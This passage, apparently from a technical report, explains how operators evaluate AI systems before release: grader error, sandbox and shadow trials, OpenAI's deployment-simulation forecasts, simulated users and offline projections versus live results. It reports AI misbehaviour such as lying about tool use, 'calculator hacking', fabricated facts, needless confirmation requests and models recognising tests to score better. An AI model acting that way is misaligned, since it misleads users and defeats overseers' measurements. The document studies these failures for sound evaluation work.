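If the share of failures the grader catches ($s$) and the share of good conversations it wrongly flags ($f$) are the same for both versions of a system, the grader understates the difference between them but usually ranks them correctly. When either rate differs between versions, the comparison can be misleading. Suppose 10% of conversations fail under both the current version and the candidate, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It catches 80% of the current version's failures but only half of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate's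 errors are more fluent. The reported failure rates are then 12.5% and 9.5%, so the candidate appears 3 points better even though both versions fail equally often.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

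Graders can make the same mistakes, so using one from another company or taking a vote among several helps less than it seems to. Some of the agreement among the models that checked AURA's grader at Disney may come from shared mistakes. The risk increases if the same grader also selects the failures used for training, as in Meituan's cycle.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each version without seeing the grader's verdict. Staff can then estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each version and solve for the true rate, $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$. In the example, this gives 10% for both. Because failures are rare, finding the around 200 real failures needed to estimate $s$ to within about 6 points means labelling some 2,000 conversations per version. Labellers also make mistakes, and may accept a confident wrong answer for the same reasons that a model does.

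### What more data can cure

For an estimate based on $n$ records, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single record's contribution. More data shrinks only the second part. Suppose an estimate from 1,000 records has a standard error of 3 points and a bias of 3 points. With 100,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.3 but the bias is unchanged, so the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points around a value that is wrong by 3.

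Whether more data helps depends on the cause of the error and on what the new records contain:

| Cause | Would more of the same log help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak support | Only if the missing actions sometimes occur | Randomising, or a smaller change |
| Choosing the winner | Yes, because there is less noise to select from | A fresh holdout, or shrinkage |
| Unrecorded reasons | No | Recording the reasons, or randomising |
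| Change over time | No, if the new records are equally old | Recent records and a short wait before release |
| Reactions and interference | No | A trial on whole groups that lasts long enough |
| Proxy outcomes | No | Following people until the real outcome is known |
| Grader error | No | Human labels from each version |

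## What does a sandbox trial add, and where does it differ from real service?

A sandbox trial shows which actions the candidate itself would take, whereas an offline estimate covers only actions that the old policy took. The offline estimate uses the real outcomes of those actions, while a trial needs a substitute for real outcomes. Trials are especially useful for language models, because two versions of a support agent hardly ever write the same reply word for word, so the log holds almost no matching records to reweight. Staff can instead run the new version on a thousand conversations and read its replies.

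### Four kinds of trial

Operators use four main kinds of trial, which differ in what is real:

| Trial | Situations | Tools and data | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded situations | Real, from the past | Recorded or simulated | None |
| Simulated users with simulated tools | Invented | Simulated | Simulated |
| Isolated copy of the system | Recorded or scripted | Real software, copied data | None, or those of staff playing customers |
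| Shadow mode | Real and current | Real for looking things up, blocked for making changes | Real, but to the policy in service |

In this form of replay, the evaluator gives the candidate recorded situations and grades all its responses, including those that differ from the log. The replay method for news articles, described earlier, discarded the records where they differed. Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, and a random sample of situations shows how often the candidate would break a rule. But replay can't show what would happen after a response. If the tutor's staff replay the rule "move up after two correct answers", they learn which pupils would move up early, but not how those pupils would cope.

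Simulated users let a conversation continue past the first reply, so a trial can include a dispute, a refund and a second complaint. Staff can also create cases that are rare in the log, such as a customer who claims the same refund twice. Meituan uses a trial of this kind, with 559 simulated cases, for its Keeta agent.

In an isolated copy, the candidate works with the real software and a copy of the data. When it issues a refund, for example, staff can check that it changed the right record. This exposes faults that a simulated tool can hide, such as a misnamed field or a missing permission. However, the copied data soon goes out of date, and scripted cases provide little evidence of how often a fault would occur in service. Staff also need to check the isolation, because a copy that still holds working keys to a payment service can pay out real money.

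Shadow mode sends each live request to both the current version and the candidate. The customer gets the current version's answer, and the system only records the candidate's. Staff see how the candidate handles today's questions, how fast it runs under real load and where it disagrees with the current version. If the candidate would have issued 900 refunds yesterday instead of 600, they can read the disputed cases before the candidate can issue real refunds. But the customer replies to the current version, so from the second turn onwards the candidate is answering in a conversation it did not conduct. An agent that must issue a refund before its next step also needs a simulated result, because shadow mode blocks the real refund.

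None of these trials shows how real users react to the candidate, which takes a live trial on a small share of them.

### How OpenAI forecasts a new model's faults

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed test of replay. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how they forecast the rate at which a new ChatGPT model will misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

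1. Sample. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. Regenerate. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live one.
3. Audit. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. They add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
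5. Check. After release, they run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's result. The grader, a version of GPT-5, labels only the last reply in each conversation.

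Much of OpenAI's traffic is missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, other companies' software that calls the models directly, and users of the coding agent Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat and may not hold for business use or long coding tasks.

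The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which are the ones it published. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team then corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with, and both corrections made the method look worse.

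### What the forecasts got right

Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave ("challenging prompts"). The two methods can be compared on the harmful-content categories, where 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 across the three new releases. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

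The whole difference comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremist content, where the challenging prompts triggered no failures in any version and so could not predict a direction of change. Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts, and simulation predicted the direction of all four correctly. When small changes are included, simulation is right on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16.

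The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual ones. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The audit would also have found the one new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran this audit in hindsight, and finding one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the method would find others.

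Rare faults are likely to escape. The chance that a fault with rate $p$ appears at least once in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A simulation of one million replies has about a 10% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

### The hypothesis that failed

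Before seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the team predicted that its forecasts would beat a very simple alternative, which was to assume that every fault stays as common as it was under the previous model. They scored each forecast by

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the observed one. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the hypothesis failed ($p = 0.66$ on the planned test). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

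| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. This scoring rule penalizes an error of a given factor more for a common fault than for a rare one, so a few common faults largely determine the average.

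Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and in those cases last period's rate is already a good forecast. Simulation was more accurate than last period's rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. An operator doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use this difference to decide when to trust a forecast. It could instead move each forecast part of the way towards last period's rate, using the size of past errors to decide how far.

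Simulation fared better in the comparison with challenging prompts, giving the better estimate of the rate in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Neither OpenAI's summary nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the failed hypothesis. The summary describes the advantage on large changes, and the article reports the 92%. Someone who read only those two would probably expect more from the method than the study supports.

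### Why the largest forecast missed

The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An approver relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release. This time GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own live conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

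$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations}} \times \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations}}{\text{GPT-5.4 observed}}.$$

The first factor measures the effect of a changed mix of prompts. The second measures how closely the simulated environment matches the live one, by comparing the same model on the same kind of conversations in both. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

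The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live version. They have since fixed this, but their study includes no new blind forecast testing how much the fix helps.

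The mix of prompts is harder to control, because people may use a better model differently. Fault rates also vary from week to week while the same model is in service. In a typical category, they varied more within one release than between two. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests sampling the most recent conversations, which the team had not done.

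Tools make a faithful environment much harder to build. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. If the unreleased model used the live systems instead, it could cause the very damage that the trial is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tool results, and gave it four aids:

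- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where harmless commands could run for real;
- a database of past tool calls and results;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on sessions from about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model was given one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing. However, the judge and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same flaws.

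### Replaying public conversations

An operator without logs, or an outside auditor, could replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replays of WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

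Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.65 overall, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An operator could use public conversations to look for common faults in a chatbot, but they are a poor substitute for an agent's own logs when that agent issues refunds.

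### How simulated users differ from real ones

Public benchmarks for support agents work much like Keeta's simulator. A language model plays the customer, and software then checks whether the final records are correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in a public benchmark with 451 people. The agent and the 165 airline and shop tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models they tested were easier customers than people were. Messages from one of them, GPT-4o, show why:

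| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The automatic check on the result was unreliable too. Of the conversations it marked as failed, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because a pass-or-fail check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal.

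Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 shop tasks chosen to vary in difficulty. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had failed every simulated run. Chance explains part of the second gap, because each task had only five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time.

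Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. A trial that uses one model as the customer for the old version and another for the new could therefore show an improvement even if the new version is no better.

The errors also differ between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A candidate that serves one group worse could pass a trial in which every simulated customer writes in much the same way.

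The causes of failure also differ. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures in the first group and 24.5% in the second. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or left out part of it. An operator that relied on the simulation would probably fix the agent's execution but overlook its failure to cope with confused customers.

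The participants in both studies were playing a role with a goal the researchers had given them, whereas real customers can lose interest. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model playing the customer read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages.

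The simulated customers resembled the buyers fairly well, but not the people who never bought. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Real non-buyers seemed to consider buying in 21.9% of messages and simulated ones in 40.1%.

Such an error matters most when it depends on the behaviour that a candidate changes. If simulation overstates the current version's result by $b_0$ and the candidate's by $b_1$, then

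$$\text{apparent gain} = \text{true gain} + (b_1 - b_0).$$

If simulated customers overstate interest equally for the current system and the candidate, the error cancels out when the two are compared. In Chen's data, they overstated interest by about 1 point after a neutral question and by about 30 points after a sales pitch. A candidate that replaced questions with pitches could therefore appear to raise interest by about 29 points on those turns without any real effect. The trial would favour pushier selling, although real customers may respond by leaving.

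Telling the simulated customer that it could be bored or impatient did not solve this. The average error almost disappeared, and the simulated non-buyers became more realistic. But the simulated buyers now resisted too much, so the difference in error between the two groups hardly changed. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings, some features of the messages became more human, but overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. Chen's result comes from one service, and no person checked the labels.

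Results also depend on which model simulates the users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies in WildChat with simulated ones. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of messages that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so a trial using it would show no extra pushback against a candidate that contradicts customers more often. Two Claude models came close to the real gap between the two rates, but one of them pushed back after half of all challenges. The study also used language models to produce its labels.

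Better simulators exist. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), ratings from simulated users with profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, in both maths tutoring and document writing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a small model built to simulate users, whose conversations passed a set of naturalness checks 71.8% of the time. It costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. But simulated users that sound natural may still make unrealistic decisions, and Chen's simulated customers failed on their decisions.

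An operator can check a simulator against its own logs, as Chen and Huang did, by stopping recorded conversations partway and comparing the simulated next message with the real one. It should run this check separately for customers who left and customers who stayed. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the versions rank in the same order.

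### Systems that recognise a test

A tutoring program's rule for moving pupils up works the same way in a sandbox as in real service, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or an unusually tidy scenario. It may have learned in training which behaviour earns a good grade, and apply that more carefully when a task looks like it will be graded.

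Let $a$ be the share of cases that a model recognises as tests, $f_r$ its failure rate in those cases and $f_u$ its failure rate in the others. The trial then reports

$$a f_r + (1-a) f_u.$$

Suppose two versions both fail 10 times in 1,000 when they don't recognise a test and 2 times in 1,000 when they do. If the current version recognises half the test cases and the candidate recognises 90%, the trial will show 6 failures per 1,000 for the current version and 2.8 for the candidate. The candidate's lower failure rate comes entirely from recognising more tests.

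Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, and they searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for any thoughts about grading or oversight:

| | Live conversations | Deployment simulation | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
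| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that a model is being tested. In these measurements GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas a candidate in a real trial continues an older model's. The GPT-5.4 forecasts cover that case for one measure. Mentions of being in a test appeared in GPT-5.4's reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in simulation and 2.2 times per 100,000 in real service.

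The measurements of written reasoning work only if a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Newer models may also recognise more tests. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's figure comes from its own samples and does not show that Astra recognised the simulated coding tasks, but it is a reason to measure test recognition and the failure rate in the same trial. In a change log entry of 9 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable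 in other settings.

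## How well have offline projections held up after release?

An operator can check an offline projection only if staff recorded it before release and measured the same outcome afterwards. Few operators have published both figures. The available studies suggest that projections from randomised logs can be fairly accurate when the system chooses among a few actions. Projections of small gains from complicated changes are much less reliable.

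### Thirty-nine past tests at Criteo

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, compared projected and measured gains for 39 live tests at Criteo, an advertising company whose recommender picks and ranks products for each viewer. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, and the outcome was a measure of clicks. For each test, they used the records of users who had kept the existing recommender to project how the new one would have performed.

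Criteo's system had recorded the probability of each ranking it chose. But there are so many possible rankings that some of the weights were enormous, and without a limit on them the confidence intervals were too wide to support any decision. Gilotte and colleagues therefore capped each weight at $c = 100$:

$$\bar w_i = \min(w_i, c).$$

In one past test, no cap could both keep the noise low enough to detect a 1% gain and guarantee a small enough bias. The first required a cap below about 100, and the second required one above $10^{23}$.

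Capping removes credit from the actions that the candidate chooses much more often than the current policy, which is where a good candidate earns its improvement. The simplest correction is the self-normalised weighting described earlier, with capped weights in place of the full ones. It assumes that the candidate does equally well in the records that lost weight and in the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Registered customers make up 10% of the total and are worth 10 each, while the others are worth 1. The candidate raises the value of registered customers to 12 and changes nothing else, so the true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the candidate also behaves most differently with registered customers, and capping removes 30% of their weight. The estimate is then

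$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 1.8,$$

and a real improvement looks like a loss. Correcting separately for each type of customer would give the right answer. Gilotte and colleagues tried this with groups of similar situations, and then with a separate correction for every situation:

| Correction for capping | Correlation with live gain | Projected improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
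|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One for each group of situations | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| One for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Even the best method accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in live gains ($0.49^2 \approx 0.24$), and 44% of the improvements it projected turned out neutral or harmful. Its projections would be a poor basis for a full release, but they are useful for deciding what to test live. Gilotte and colleagues argue that missing an improvement is the worse error at that stage, because a change wrongly projected to help uses up one live test, while a rejected improvement never reaches users.

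With only 39 tests, the correlations are uncertain, and the uncorrected one could easily be positive. Gilotte and colleagues also designed the last two methods themselves and compared them on one company's tests. Another operator would have to repeat the comparison on its own past releases, which is possible if it kept the logs and propensities.

### Live tests can also pick the wrong version

Some mismatches between projections and live results come from errors in the live results. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) built an artificial test environment with two recommendation policies, A and B, where B was truly better. Over 10,000 repetitions, comparing the average outcomes of two live groups picked the worse policy 27.49% of the time, while inverse propensity scoring on A's log alone picked it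 9.05% of the time. Inverse propensity scoring also made fewer errors in most of the other tests, which varied how similar the two policies were.

The offline estimate for each policy was noisier than the live average, but choosing between policies depends on the difference between the two estimates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_A - \hat V_B) = \text{Var}(\hat V_A) + \text{Var}(\hat V_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat V_A, \hat V_B).$$

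In a live test, different users see A and B, so the covariance between the two estimates is zero. Offline, both estimates use the same records, so an unusually easy batch of users raises both and largely cancels out of the difference between them.

Suppose policy B is better than policy A by 2.5 points. If each live average has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.2, and choosing the policy with the higher live average gives the wrong answer about 28% of the time. If the offline estimates each have a standard error of 5 but a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 2.2, and the error rate falls to about 13%.

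This result concerns only sampling error. In the artificial environment, users do not change between the log and the test or react to the new policy, so most of the problems that make offline estimates wrong in practice are absent. Konishi and colleagues use the same cancellation to improve live tests, not to replace them. They compare each of the two policies with a hypothetical one halfway between them, and report that this method needs half as much live data for the same error rate. The practical lesson for operators is to check the confidence interval of a live result before concluding that it contradicts the projection.

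### Tutors that first chose at random

Two teaching systems collected logs by choosing at random, used them to select a policy, and then tested that policy on new pupils.

*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) studied Refraction, a game in which players learn fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. At six points, the game chooses which concept to teach next. For about six weeks it chose at random among the permitted concepts, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. The aim was to keep people playing, so the score was the number of concepts each player completed after the first.

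With six choices in a row, few players will have followed any given policy to the end. The rules allow 560 fixed sequences, so even if nobody had quit, each would have had about 20 players on average. Mandel and colleagues therefore weighted each reward only by the choices that came before it:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{6} r_{i,t}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}{\pi_0(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})},$$

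where $m$ is the number of players and $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward after choice $t$. A concept completed after the second choice counts if the first two choices match, whatever happened later. The estimate therefore uses much more of the log than it would if only complete matches counted.

Mandel and colleagues compared about two dozen candidates this way. They split the log into five consecutive periods and tested each candidate on a period it had not learned from, because the players changed over time, for instance during school holidays. They also found that a better model of the players does not necessarily give a better policy. The model with 20 hidden states predicted players' behaviour best, but the one with 10 led to the policy with the highest projected score.

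They then tried four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy with the best projection scored 32% higher than both random choice and the game designers' chosen order, a difference of 0.38 concepts per player ($p = 0.002$ against random choice). The best fixed sequence was not significantly better than random. All four live averages fell within the 95% intervals of their projections, but those intervals were wide, so this is a lenient test. The stronger evidence is that the policy with the best projection also had the highest live score.

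Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, report a much larger trial at CK-12, a non-profit organisation that offers online science courses. When a pupil answers a question wrongly, the system shows one piece of help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, and the pupil tries again. For several months it chose the help at random, and it recorded 23.8 million such choices. Schmucker and colleagues then selected the most promising help for each question and compared this policy with random choice in 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, the results were:

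| Outcome | Projected, random to selected help | Live, random to selected help |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 55.1% to 66.4% | 58.5% to 68.3% |
| Session reached ten correct answers | 82.0% to 82.7% | 67.6% to 71.2% |

The projected gain on second attempts was 11.3 points and the live gain was 9.8. The two figures are close but not strictly comparable, because the projection averages over individual pieces of help and the live figure averages over sessions. The projection also left out sessions in which the pupil answered fewer than five different questions, which probably explains its higher completion rates.

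The gain in completed sessions was about five times the projection. One likely reason is that each record in the log shows the effect of one piece of help in a session where the rest was chosen at random. In the live trial, the new policy chose all the help, so its benefits could add up. An operator that projects the effect of one decision on a long-term outcome may therefore underestimate the benefit of a policy that makes many such decisions.

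Second attempts also improved in the other five courses, by 4.0 to 8.3 points. But random help is a weak baseline. On biology questions with a lesson paragraph, always showing the paragraph had a projected success rate of 61.5%, compared with 67.3% for the selected help. A simple rule might therefore have captured perhaps half of the gain, but the live trial did not include one.

### Simulated pupils and the robust evaluation matrix

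When a tutoring system has no randomised log, staff can fit a model of how pupils learn and test a new teaching policy on simulated pupils. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that this can overestimate how well the policy will work. If staff use the same model to design the policy and simulate the pupils, a policy that relies on the model's mistakes can still do well in the simulation.

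The proposed remedy is to test each policy on several different models of the pupil and set out the results in a matrix. In an invented example, staff compare three ways of ordering exercises by projecting the average test score out of 20 under three models. They designed one of these, the drill order, using the model in which pupils learn from practice and never forget.

| Order of exercises | Pupils never forget | Pupils forget | Pupils need earlier topics first |
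|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Drill | 14.5 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Mixed | 12.9 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

The drill order gains 2.5 points under the model used to design it, but it does worse than the current order if pupils forget. The mixed order gains less than a point, but it does so under every model, so it is the safer candidate for a live test.

Doroudi and colleagues apply the matrix method to a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task. They argue that it can identify policies that may help real pupils and flag ones that may not. Two cases can't establish how often its warnings are right. The method also depends on real differences between the models. If none of them accounts for boredom, a policy that bores pupils could score well under all of them.

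A live trial can also fail to check a projection because it is too small or tests the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes software that teaches children about volume through a story. An automated guide chooses between hints, encouragement, guiding questions and a smiley face. The researchers compared 108 combinations of training settings offline. The policy they chose had a higher estimated value than the earlier guide's policy in most of their ten random splits of the log.

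Ruan and colleagues then tried it on 35 new children. Scores on an eight-question test rose by 0.7 points with the guide and fell by 0.2 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.28$). The trial could not have confirmed the projection anyway, because the projection compared two versions of the guide and the control group had neither the guide nor the story. They report that the children with the lowest initial scores benefited most, both in this trial and in their larger first study.

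### Why Khan Academy relies on live experiments

There is little evidence for language models beyond OpenAI's deployment simulation, which had mixed results, and Keeta's support agent. The agent's offline score rose with each of the five updates, and live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 rose with four of them. That is encouraging, but both measures were rising over the period, so they would have tended to agree even if the offline score did not predict satisfaction.

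Khan Academy, an online education provider, has largely stopped using offline tests to decide which changes improve its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff used to refine the tutor against offline datasets but now use them only to check that a change is fit to show to pupils. Staff read some of the tutor's replies, run a live experiment for one or two weeks, and launch the change if the measures improve.

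Khan Academy's offline tests cover only a single reply from the tutor, but the outcomes that matter most depend on what the pupil does next, such as whether the pupil solves the following exercise without help. Staff also have to remove personal information from the test datasets and update them as pupils' behaviour changes.

The datasets were also too small to measure further progress once the tutor did well on them. One contains 63 conversations in which an earlier version gave away the answer. If a new version handles 80% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. The live experiments that improved pupils' success on the next exercise raised it by only about 3%, and this dataset could hardly detect a change of that size.

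An offline test that counted only how often the tutor gave away the final answer would have shown one change to be a large improvement with no drawback. In this experiment, staff shortened the guidance the tutor receives from a separate component that checks the mathematics. In live use, the tutor gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, but a measure of pupils' active thinking also fell by 18.1%. Udeshi and colleagues think pupils who could no longer get the answer spent more of the conversation asking for it.

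A two-week live experiment can also overstate a change's lasting benefit. Khan Academy's main measures improve during US holidays, probably because the pupils who use the site then are more motivated. Pupils who want the answer also find new ways to get it after each change, so part of the gain disappears after launch.

Udeshi and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments in five months and report cumulative gains of 10% in success on the next exercise and 14% in active thinking. With so many experiments and several measures in each, some apparent gains will be due to chance. One result that they list as significant, a gain of 3.37% ± 3.79%, has an interval that includes zero. They explain why one operator lost confidence in offline tests, but they don't publish offline projections beside the live results, so readers can't tell how inaccurate those tests were.

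### What the better forecasts have in common

Four of these systems offer enough detail to compare the conditions behind each projection:

| System | How the log arose | Choices behind each outcome | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK-12 | Uniformly random help | One, usually among 3 to 7 options | Short-term gain close to the projection |
| Refraction | Random choice among permitted concepts | Up to six | Projected winner won |
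| Criteo | Recorded probabilities over rankings | One, among a vast number of rankings | Moderate correlation at best |
| Ruan and colleagues' guide | A policy that was still learning | Many | Inconclusive |

Randomisation works best when there are few enough options for each to appear often. Randomised logs helped both tutoring systems, and CK-12 had at least 100 records for every piece of help it evaluated. At Criteo, knowing the probability of each ranking of products was not enough, because a particular ranking might never have appeared in the log.

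Short sequences of decisions help for the same reason. The sequence in Refraction had six choices, and Mandel and colleagues warn that their method would need a very large amount of randomised data for longer ones. A support conversation with twenty decisions is much longer than the sequences tested in either tutor.

A projection error also matters more when the effect is small. CK-12 was looking for a gain of about 11 points and Criteo for about 1%, so an error of half a point would hardly matter to CK-12 but could reverse a decision at Criteo. This complicates the earlier advice to make small changes, because small changes usually have small effects.

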